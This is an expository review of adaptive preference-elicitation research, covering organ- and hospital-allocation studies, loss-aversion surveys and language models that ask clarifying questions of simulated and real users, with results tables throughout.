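Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the resulting utility, using US transplant data from January to March 2019. They then simulated its decisions from April to December and compared it with current US rules, which sort patients into tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, and then by waiting time. They also compared it with a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life, and with an ideal policy that has full information about every future donor and patient.

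| Result | Current rules | Most years of life | Elicited weights | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility as a share of the ideal policy's | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

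The policy with the elicited weights achieved 95 percent of the ideal policy's utility, compared with 66 percent for current rules. But the simple policy achieved 92 percent, so about nine tenths of the improvement required knowing only that years of life matter most to people. The elicited weights mainly helped patients from disadvantaged communities and those who are hard to match, but reduced the life gained per heart by about a tenth of a year.

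These percentages also depend on whose weights define the utility. The researchers recruited participants through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The 66 percent figure therefore measures how far current rules depart from this group's priorities. Patients or the wider public might weigh the six goals differently. The years of life gained are statistical estimates, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived under a different allocation.

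### Asking about results or about patients

In most earlier studies of organ allocation, people chose between patients, or between reasons for giving a patient priority. In the official US exercise for a newer scoring system, which is already used for lungs, participants say which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends, a distinction they trace to a 2015 paper on kidney exchange by John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm.

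Someone who cares about results has to predict what a rule would do across thousands of transplants before answering a question about individual patients. For example, they may favor the sickest patients to save lives. But those patients may die soon after the operation, so the rule could reduce the total years of life gained. Given the results people want, an optimizer can work out these consequences far better than a survey participant can.

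The argument is persuasive if people care only about results. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that some features people consider morally important may have no direct effect on future consequences. For example, some people think a patient's past crimes should affect who gets a kidney. Others might think crimes must never count, or that between two similar patients, the one who has waited longer should go first. These are preferences about procedure, and two policies with the same six results can differ on all of them.

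Age is a more practical concern. A policy that maximizes years of life will tend to favor younger patients, but none of the six measures shows the ages of heart recipients. A participant who considers this unfair cannot express that, however many comparisons they answer. Adding transplant rates by age group would reveal the effect, but not whether the policy used age as a reason. A system could first ask people which reasons for choosing a patient are unacceptable, then ask them to weigh the results of policies that don't use those reasons.

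People may also disagree with the goal itself. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, point out that designers usually ask people how much they value each item and then maximize the total, without asking whether the total is the right goal. They use a standard model in which people dislike inequality:

value to me = my utility − α × (average amount others are ahead of me) − β × (average amount others are behind me)

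The first term counts only people who are ahead, and the second counts only people who are behind. Suppose two people can receive utilities of 10 and 2, or 5.5 each, and both have α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. The first option has the higher total, 12 instead of 11. But after subtracting the inequality terms, it is worth 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 to one person and 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 to the other. Its total falls to 7.2, while the equal split is still worth 11. A designer who asked only about the items would choose the first option, even though these two people value it less overall.

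Shirali and colleagues prove that taking inequality into account reduces the ordinary total by no more than an amount proportional to people's aversion to inequality, however many people are involved. But one person can still lose a great deal. The analysis is theoretical, and they did not test how people would answer questions about α and β.

### A direct comparison with random questions

Random questions did far worse than adaptive ones in the heart study's simulations. But the study had no comparison group of people who answered random questions, so it does not show how much adaptive questioning helped its participants.

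Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked online workers to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to compare policies for allocating critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients. The 25 policies ranked patients by age and waiting time. Using British data, the researchers simulated each policy's results, including years of life saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed. Participants therefore chose between the results of policies that a hospital could adopt, whereas some outcomes in the heart study may have been unattainable.

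Each person answered a set of ten adaptive questions and a set of ten random ones. The order of the sets was random, and three unrelated puzzles separated them to clear the person's memory. The adaptive method chose each question to improve its final recommendation the most in the worst case. It considered every set of weights consistent with the answers so far, allowing for a limited amount of error. The program then used the same cautious rule to produce one recommendation from each set of answers, and asked the participant which they preferred.

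Of 250 recruits, 193 passed the researchers' checks. The adaptive questions led to the preferred policy for 94 people and the random questions for 61, while the other 38 were indifferent or received the same recommendation from both. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur in about one in a hundred experiments. The adaptive questions were clearly better on average, but they did worse for 39 percent of the people who had a preference.

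This test uses the participant's own judgment instead of an assumed utility function. But that judgment was a single choice, which might have been different on another day, and preferring one recommendation does not make it the best of the 25. Participants averaged six and a half minutes for 21 comparisons and three puzzles, or about 16 seconds each. Every policy came with 14 figures, so some participants probably looked at only a few figures per policy.

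A method that adapts to each person is useful only if people differ. Johnston and colleagues found that 128 of the 193 participants gave a unique sequence of answers to the adaptive questions, although some of that variety may have come from carelessness.

### Measuring attitudes to loss

Economists have used adaptive questions on much larger samples to estimate how people weigh losses against gains. In the usual model, a gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^ρ. A person with a lower ρ is more cautious about gambling for gains. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, meaning that losses count for more than equal gains, and one with λ below 1 is loss tolerant.

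One question cannot separate these two influences. Someone will refuse a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $5 if λ is greater than 2^ρ. When ρ is 1, λ must be above 2, but when ρ is 0.5, a λ of 1.5 is enough. Questions with no possible loss help estimate ρ, and questions with both gains and losses can then reveal λ.

Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) combines both kinds, always asking the question expected to reveal the most about ρ and λ. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) used it in representative surveys of 3,000 Americans, who were paid real money based on their choices. Between 47 and 57 percent were loss tolerant, compared with 16 to 32 percent in samples of university students. Earlier studies, mostly with students, had found an average of 33 percent.

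Adaptive questions can detect preferences that a fixed list misses. Chapman and colleagues describe an earlier survey with 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it couldn't identify people willing to take a gamble that did. DOSE offers such gambles to people whose answers suggest they might accept them, even though its starting probabilities in this study assumed considerable loss aversion.

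The main finding, widespread loss tolerance, did not depend on adaptive questions. When Chapman and colleagues offered everyone a coin flip that won $10 or lost $12, 60 percent of a representative sample of 1,000 accepted, compared with 28 percent of students. Economists had predicted about 30 percent for both groups. Careless answers are an unlikely explanation. People answering at random would have accepted each gamble about half the time, but only 39 percent of the representative sample chose an even chance of $15 over a certain $5.90. Traditional price lists produced similar estimates of loss tolerance.

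The advantage of DOSE is that it estimates each person's preferences separately, so researchers can compare the estimates with what people report about their lives. Loss-tolerant people reported more recent gambling, a larger share of their assets in stocks and more financial shocks. Measures of risk aversion generally did not predict such behavior. Although the behavior is self-reported, these correlations are better evidence that DOSE measures a real trait than successful predictions of more lottery choices would be.

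*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that DOSE was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, it was faster, and its estimates of attitudes to risk and delay were more stable over time. This stability suggests less random error in the estimates, although preference reversals can be stable too.

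### Reporting preferences without adaptive questions

Some systems ask people to state their preferences directly, without comparisons. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) studied one that assigns university courses. It gives each student a nearly equal budget of artificial money and looks for prices at which students can have their favorite affordable schedules without overfilling classes. It can do this only if students accurately describe what they want.

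Experiments on such systems usually assign participants preferences, which makes mistakes easy to detect but does not test whether people can report their own. Budish and Kessler instead used participants' real preferences for courses. The reports were accurate enough for the system to reduce envy between students, and the results helped persuade the Wharton business school to adopt it. But reporting mistakes did meaningful harm. Participants found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred.

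This supports methods that ask only for comparisons and calculate the strength of preferences from the answers, though the experiment did not test adaptive questions. A direct report also stays closer to the person's own concerns, because a student can give a course a high score for any reason, including one that no designer would have listed as an attribute.

### When adaptive questions backfire

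Mistaken assumptions can make adaptive questioning less efficient than asking random questions. Keswani and colleagues tested this in simulations of active learning, computer scientists' term for adaptive questioning. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The boundary method selects the pair closest to a tie under the current model, and the Bayesian method selects the question with the highest information gain. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested the learned model on 1,000 new pairs.

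In the first set of simulations, people's preferences changed partway through. Some people began to consider only one feature, some began to consider more, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within 10 to 20 questions of the change. Before the change, both adaptive methods had chosen questions to refine their estimate of the old preferences. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, they often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

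Adaptive methods also lost much of their advantage when the learner's model had the wrong form. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, while the learner assumed fixed weights. In other simulations, the importance of one feature depended on another, or people used information the learner lacked. The benefit of choosing questions carefully shrank as the mismatch grew. With if-then rules and few features, the adaptive methods were sometimes less accurate than random questioning.

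The effect of noisy answers depended on where the noise came from. Keswani and colleagues first added the same amount of random error to every comparison, which causes most mistakes when two options are nearly equal. Adaptive methods favor these difficult questions, and the boundary method lost its advantage over random questioning when the noise was high. The Bayesian method stayed ahead. It chooses questions by information gain, which gives a low score to questions that people would answer almost at random, such as the one about the robot's near-identical speeds.

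They then made the weights vary from one question to the next. Neither adaptive method did noticeably better than random questioning at almost any level of noise, because no question avoids this kind of noise. Suppose the better option in a pair is ahead by half a standard deviation of the noise, so people choose it 69 percent of the time. If every difference between the two options doubles, a fixed error matters less, and people choose the better option 84 percent of the time. But if the weights vary, the error in the comparison doubles too, and people still choose the better option 69 percent of the time.

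A designer can reduce some of these problems by ignoring the first few answers, giving recent answers more weight or using a more flexible model. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that most of these remedies require knowing which problem to expect.

The human trials are more encouraging, but they mostly avoided the worst of these conditions. Participants in the Covid trial answered only ten adaptive questions within a few minutes, which left little time for their views to change, and the method allowed for some inconsistency. The trial used the same linear model for both sets of answers, so it could show that adaptive questions were better without showing that the model was right. DOSE estimated only a few features of each person's preferences. The heart study had six measures, close to the five-feature simulations in which the Bayesian method recovered preferences well. The study's final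 check came after all the adaptive questions, so a large late change of mind would probably have lowered the 80 percent accuracy.

The kidney studies had eight features and shifting weights, which is closer to the conditions in which adaptive methods failed. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both adaptive and random questions about moral choices. The Covid trial did this in a single short sitting, so it cannot show whether the advantage of adaptive questions would last if people changed their minds about what matters.

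## Language models questioning simulated users

The adaptive methods in these trials had people compare options described by a fixed list of attributes. A language model can ask about anything in ordinary words, but training one to ask well takes more conversations than volunteers can supply, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. One training run described below allowed for up to 76,800 conversations.

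### How a simulated test works

The tester gives a preference profile to the program that plays the user, and gives an incomplete request to the questioner. The questioner either has a limited number of questions or receives a small penalty for each one, and must then produce a result. The tester scores that result against the hidden profile.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a test of this kind called ADAPT, in which a simulated household robot makes breakfast for one of 16 characters. The character may ask only for an omelet, but their hidden profile includes preferences for non-dairy milk and for having drinks served first. The score is the share of the character's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. A robot that never asks questions satisfies about 29 percent, and one that sees the whole profile in advance satisfies 65.5 percent. Perfect questioning could add about 37 percentage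 points with this language model. The remaining failures come from poor planning, which asking questions would not fix.

### Prompting, training and keeping probabilities

The simplest questioner is a language model told to ask when something is unclear. In a common version called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before each question or action.

Another approach is to train the model on questions that led to good results. STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024) generates conversations with simulated users and trains the model on the best ones, judged by how likely they make the answer that a fully informed model would give (Pranav M R, Cherep et al., 2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*). A later method, Reflection-DPO, compares the model's actions with those of a teacher that has the user's profile, and trains the model to ask for the information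 the teacher had.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates training examples without a hidden profile. It has several language models answer the same request and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign that the request is unclear. For each possible question, it simulates a reply, collects new answers and measures how much the disagreement falls. The question that reduces disagreement most becomes a training example. This method would miss any assumption common to all the answers, such as that a traveler wants an economy seat.

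Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model proposes candidate profiles, predicts how someone with each profile would reply to a question, and scores how well each profile fits the conversation so far. REVOIR converts these scores into probabilities and asks a question only if the value of information outweighs the burden of asking.

### One conversation, step by step

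Suppose a traveler asks for a flight to Washington. The assistant considers three profiles and estimates how much each would value the available flights.

| Profile | Starting probability | Cheap overnight flight with a stop | Fast overnight direct flight | Daytime direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the lowest fare | 50% | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Wants the shortest trip | 30% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Hates flying overnight | 20% | 1 | 2 | 10 |

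The cheap flight has the highest expected value, 5.8, so an assistant that could not ask questions would book it. This assistant instead asks whether the traveler would pay $150 more to arrive six hours sooner. It predicts that 10 percent of people with the first profile would say yes, compared with 90 percent with the second and 60 percent with the third.

The traveler says yes. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.12. Dividing these by their total, 0.44, gives the new probabilities in the table below, and the fast overnight flight becomes the best choice.

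Next, the assistant considers asking whether an overnight flight is acceptable. It expects "I'd rather not" from 30, 20 and 90 percent of people with the three profiles, respectively, or about 40 percent overall. That reply would change the booking, which makes the question worth 1.4 before subtracting the penalty for asking. The assistant asks, and the traveler answers, "I'd rather not."

| Stage | Lowest fare | Shortest trip | Hates overnight | Best flight | Expected value |
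|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 50% | 30% | 20% | Cheap overnight | 5.8 |
| After "yes" to paying more | 11% | 61% | 27% | Fast overnight | 7.1 |
| After "I'd rather not" | 8% | 31% | 61% | Daytime direct | 8.2 |

The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even if the traveler fits none of the three profiles. If a traveler cares mostly about flying with a particular airline, the assistant would still assign them one of these profiles, and it could become quite sure of it even though it is wrong.

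### What made the questioners better

The ADAPT results show how much this problem matters. The table covers characters whose profiles the questioner had not seen before.

| Method | Questions asked | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| STaR-GATE | 2.0 | 33.5% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Always asks | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, complete profiles | 2.0 | 33.0% |
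| REVOIR, separate preferences | 2.2 | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 2.0 | 56.0% |
| Sees the profile in advance | 0 | 65.5% |

When REVOIR kept probabilities for six complete profiles, it did no better than prompting. It improved greatly when it kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, such as butter over oil. Six profiles cover almost none of the 65,536 ways that 16 yes-or-no preferences can combine.

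Both versions asked roughly two questions, so the gain did not come from asking more. It could have come from better questions or better use of the answers. Listing 16 aspects of breakfast may also have improved the robot's plan by itself, but the comparison did not include a version that made the list without asking questions.

The examples in the last REVOIR row are the complete profiles of 12 other characters, which show what people in this test tend to want. REVOIR scored slightly higher, 58.8 percent, when the user was one of those 12, but then the examples included the user's own profile. In all these tests, the penalty for asking a question was almost zero. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although the robot that saw the user's profile did better. It may have stopped too soon because it looked only one question ahead.

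Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, isolate the choice of question more cleanly. Two of their three tests used real people's answers, one from survey respondents on political questions and the other from students on math problems. The third was a game of Twenty Questions in which a language model wrote the answers. The researchers trained the model Llama-3.1-8B to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones, then tested it on new people. In each trial, the model could choose from 20 questions to ask and had to predict the answers to five others.

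This method treats uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about their unseen answers, without using a list of profiles. It asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty the most. It predicted answers better than both an untrained model that asked random questions and a trained model that asked the questions most similar in wording to the five targets.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of question mattered by keeping the trained model the same and changing only how it chose questions. Choosing by information gain worked better than choosing at random, and planning several questions ahead worked better still. The advantage was larger for answers that less than half of the population gave. A model can guess common opinions without asking, so well-chosen questions help most with people whose opinions are unusual.

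Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing one question at a time captures at least 63 percent of the information that the best set of questions would provide, as measured by the trained model. The proof assumes that a question never becomes more informative after the user answers other questions. The earlier example about seats and meals breaks this assumption, because a question about seats became more informative once the traveler said seats mattered.

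Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions when it could ask only a few. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. The model received the shortened description and questioned a simulated user who knew the full one. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered. The researchers ran 32 conversations for each description and reinforced those that scored above the average for that description.

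With one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details and the trained model 78.2 percent. Without questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 percent respectively, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guessing. Part of it may have come from asking for more at once, since the trained model's questions were at least 22 words longer on average and drew longer replies.

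When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, it asked too few and recovered less than when it had to ask one per missing detail. Training had not taught it when to stop, because during training it had always asked until it ran out of questions or the user stopped answering.

Better timing explains more of REVOIR's advantage in a second test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which uses ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* when the user doesn't specify which version of the film. The closest comparison is a program identical to REVOIR except that it values questions by information gain. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model and the most generous limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553 out of 1, while the other program asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an assistant given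 the correct answer to rephrase scored 0.619.

The difference in timing was clearer when simulated users could correct a wrong answer. Under the strictest limits on message length, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 1.9 to 1.0, while the other program's rose from 2.0 to 2.2. Their scores were nearly equal.

An assistant can score well on this test without understanding the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every method that asked questions because it answered several interpretations at once. Its answer to the Santa question named five actors, and the scoring rules did not penalize the extra names.

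### Ask, relax or act

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test whether a model can identify when a question is necessary. In one type of task, a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is missing. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask about it. If no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting time, more information about preferences will not help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

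The tasks come in pairs, and the model needs to intervene in only one task of each pair, by asking a question or proposing a change. A model that always asks therefore gets at most one of each pair right. On 4,320 tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 percent of the time and got both members of a pair right 85.6 percent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Its error rate was 14 percent on those tasks and less than 1 percent on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with rates of about 22 and 4 percent.

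These errors depended heavily on the instructions. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both members right 76.7 percent of the time with the original instructions and 98.3 percent of the time when Li and colleagues spelled out what a response had to contain. The model also used answers well. On tasks that required intervention, it reached a correct final decision 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent when it received the missing information without having to ask.

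The improvement came from better timing, but timing is unusually easy to judge in these tasks because they list every possible objective and omit at most one comparison between neighboring options in a ranking. Ordinary requests don't show what information is missing, so timing is harder to judge there.

With vaguer requests, models tend to ask too few questions. Dai and colleagues tested 14 models with simulated users who began with requests as vague as wanting to keep a child busy, then gradually became more specific. The models had to identify the intended task or product among 15 candidates. On average, they succeeded 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in coding. GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, typically committed to an answer within about two turns.

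Dai and colleagues also had 50 people question the simulated shoppers, who in this version started with a more specific request. The people identified the right product 48 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best model and about 25 percent for the median model. The models' weakness was in asking questions rather than interpreting answers, since their median success rate rose to 49.5 percent when they guessed from the people's conversations instead of their own.

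This comparison covers only five products, and the lead over the best model is small enough to be due to chance. People also did worse than all 14 models on a score that gives partial credit for ranking the right product highly and subtracts a little for each turn. They may have taken little care ranking the products they had not chosen.

Training a small model on this score raised its success rate in shopping from 15.2 to 23.6 percent and reduced the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53 to 19 percent. Its uncertainty fell less during a conversation than it had before training, so much of the benefit came from avoiding unjustified confidence.

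### What a simulated user leaves out

The instructions for ADAPT's simulated user remove several difficulties described in earlier sections. The program must keep its answers consistent with its earlier ones and, if the character has no strong preference, say so and name the acceptable options. Real people change their answers to difficult questions and may not know whether they are indifferent. The simulated user also has a complete profile before the first question, so the test cannot show whether a question revealed a preference or created one.

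The simulated user can also be too easy to predict. In ADAPT, the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the user and predicts the user's replies for REVOIR, with almost identical instructions for both roles. REVOIR's response model is therefore close to perfect, which it could not be for a person.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided this in the test with ambiguous questions by having a different model play the user. They also tried a user who gave non-answers to 20 percent of questions, such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR still scored highest or very close to it. But an assistant can easily recognize such replies as uninformative, unlike a confident answer based on a misunderstanding.

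A simulated user keeps answering questions unless its designer makes it stop. Pranav M R and colleagues built an impatient version that stopped at random, with a probability that rose as the conversation went on. Training an assistant with this user brought no advantage, even when the test user was also impatient. In that test, the assistant recovered 65.9 percent of the details, compared with 69.1 percent for an assistant trained with a patient user.

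Some studies have compared simulated users with people. In one, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people at their university to read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. The study did not test how people would have replied to the language model's questions.

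Dai and colleagues tested three assistants with real people, about 25 for each assistant. Each person named a product they had bought on Amazon, then answered questions from an assistant trying to identify it. The researchers then repeated the test with a simulated buyer for each product. On average, the assistants identified the right product 40.9 percent of the time with people and 42.0 percent with simulated buyers.

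On the score with partial credit, GPT-5.4 led the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 0.35 with people but by only 0.09 with simulated buyers. The samples are small, but a simulation can apparently match the average score with people and still be wrong about how much better one assistant is than another. The simulation's design also affects the scores. When Dai and colleagues removed the part that made simulated buyers reveal their wishes gradually, GPT-5.4's score rose from about 1.0 to 1.2.

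Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained assistant on 76 people, who each described six pictures and answered questions for as long as they liked. An image generator then tried to recreate each picture from the assistant's final description. The trained assistant's questions increased the similarity to the original by 0.016, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model's questions. Training therefore helped with real people too, but only slightly on this measure. Participants' first descriptions were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, which left less for questions to add.

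People also stopped for reasons the simulation left out. They answered 2.8 questions per picture from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained one. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, whereas the simulated user's patience did not depend on what it had already said.

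In both studies, people knew what they wanted the assistant to find. Dai and colleagues' participants had already bought the product, and those in the other study could look at the picture throughout. Neither study shows how the assistants would do with someone who is still deciding.

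## Language models questioning real people

To test whether questions help people who have not settled what they want, researchers need participants whose preferences nobody has written down in advance. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas ran such a trial for *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which they released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2025. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person for five minutes. A model then uses the transcript to predict that person's judgments about new cases.

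### Five minutes of questions

Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles they would want to read, in which of 28 situations they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, or which of 54 strings of text they thought were valid email addresses. The email task is more about what people believe than what they want, but it has many exceptions that few people think of in advance.

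Each participant used one method to convey their views.

| Method | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Written description | Wrote a paragraph for up to five minutes |
| Existing examples | Judged real articles, drawn at random or from 15 groups of similar articles |
| GATE, invented examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine |
| GATE, yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" |
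| GATE, open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them |

For each test case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers tracked how far this score rose above its starting level over the five minutes and measured the area under the curve, which gives more credit for early gains. If two methods both end with a gain of 0.10, one that climbs steadily for a minute and then levels off scores 1.8 times as much as one that climbs steadily for all five.

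Open questions scored significantly higher than written descriptions in the article and email tasks, and about the same in the bread task. They also beat existing examples, which the researchers tried only for articles.

In the email task, open questions beat written descriptions, but only the invented examples did significantly better than asking nothing. The descriptions were misleading and slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy compared with knowing nothing about the person. One participant, for example, wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

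Much of the advantage also came from speed. After the full five minutes, the GATE methods were generally still ahead, but not always by enough to rule out chance. The researchers conclude that these methods gather useful information quickly and then level off, so a longer conversation might add little.

It is unclear which style of question works best. The preprint of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* emphasizes yes-or-no questions, which beat written descriptions in all three tasks, though not significantly in the bread task. The published version emphasizes open questions. Each combination of task and method had only 19 to 31 participants, too few to distinguish between methods that perform similarly.

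Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Writing also gave people false confidence. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 on average, but at only 3.9 after they saw the test articles. In the bread task, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

The researchers checked whether the questions had changed people's views by comparing how many participants said yes to each test case in the group that answered questions and the group that wrote a description. The shares were similar, which rules out a large shift in one direction, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out. People who spent five minutes writing may also have formed preferences as they wrote, so the comparison cannot show that either group had those preferences beforehand.

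This trial used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models. When the researchers had the newer GPT-4o make predictions from the same transcripts, open questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind in the email task. GPT-4o was more easily misled by stray answers. Pranav M R and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues, tested newer models, but only on people who already knew what the assistant had to find.

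### Letting a statistical model choose the question

In GATE, GPT-4 decided what to ask without keeping explicit probabilities. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a language model and a statistical model. Its system, OPEN, also learns which news articles people want to read.

GPT-4 first lists ten features of an article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by how much they are likely to matter. A statistical model gives each feature a weight and starts with more uncertainty about the features that GPT-4 ranked higher. Each question compares two options with two features each. Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and so 990 possible comparisons. The statistical model selects the comparison with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an invented article to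 illustrate each option. After the person chooses, the statistical model updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Handa and colleagues scored each method by how much its predictions improved and how quickly. Each group had 39 to 48 people. Comparing the groups shows what each part of the system contributed.

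From the same answers to OPEN's questions, the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It also predicted them better from questions it had chosen itself than from comparisons GPT-4 had chosen, but it needed GPT-4 to word its questions. When participants instead had to interpret the lists of features themselves, the predictions became much worse, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused."

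Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted the participants' choices poorly, even after the researchers converted them into weights in two different ways. One reason is that a ranking leaves out how much each feature matters. Suppose a reader ranks science first, sport second and politics third. They would choose an article about science over one about both sport and politics if their weights were 5, 2 and 1, but not if they were 5, 4 and 3. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept only the order of OPEN's learned weights, so the poor predictions may not be entirely due to people misjudging what matters to them.

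In the trial, open questions did far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions, but comparisons did best overall when the statistical model both chose them and interpreted the answers. Handa and colleagues could not combine open questions with the statistical model, because it accepts only choices between listed features. The overall advantage of comparisons may therefore reflect GPT-4's weakness at weighing people's answers more than any weakness in open questions.

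### What open questions can recover

A learner can use comparisons to infer preferences only about the attributes in its model. Suppose an assistant describes flights by price, duration and route, but its model of the traveler's utility includes only price and duration. The traveler avoids connections in countries where they would need a transit visa, so they sometimes turn down a cheaper, faster flight. The assistant has no weight for visas, so it treats these refusals as careless answers. Asking "What would make you turn down a flight?" could reveal the problem in one answer.

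An open answer can also carry more information than a closed one. If a reader's favorite topic is equally likely to be any of 1,024, naming it conveys 10 bits, as much as the answers to ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions. An assistant that offers only ten topics may never learn it.

People's reasons can help an assistant predict how they would judge other cases. GPT-4 asked one GATE participant whether stealing bread is ethical if you could afford to buy it but the store is closed. The participant said no, because getting in would damage the store. Beyond settling that one case, this reason suggests that the participant might judge differently if the bread were outside the door, which a model can then check. GPT-4 had asked a yes-or-no question, but the participant could add a reason because GATE let people answer in their own words. The trial therefore did not compare open questions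 with strictly closed ones.

The reasons people give can mislead, though. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, some people gave detailed reasons for preferring an answer they had rejected. An assistant can treat a stated reason as a possibility to test. If the traveler mentions transit visas in response to an open question, it can ask whether they would accept a connection that requires one if it saved them $500. This comparison measures how much the concern matters to them. Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version of OPEN could add features when its existing ones fail to explain someone's answers, but they kept the ten features fixed in their trial.

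A poor questioner can also waste an open conversation. Participants in the OPEN trial complained that GPT-4 repeated itself, and one wrote that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'." Mixtral, an open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-4 in GATE, but after one participant's answers showed a liking for post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might build resilience in an emergency.

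### How being asked changes what people accept

Questions can also affect how carefully people check the assistant's answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half received an answer immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

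Each scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In one scenario, participants needed a smart lock within a week and could either install it themselves or have someone do it. The assistant asked participants about two of the three preferences and followed their replies. Every participant received one correct answer and two that broke a requirement. For example, a faulty answer might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the fault by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

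| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 66% |
| Fault named in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Change requested because of a preference | 19% | 11% |

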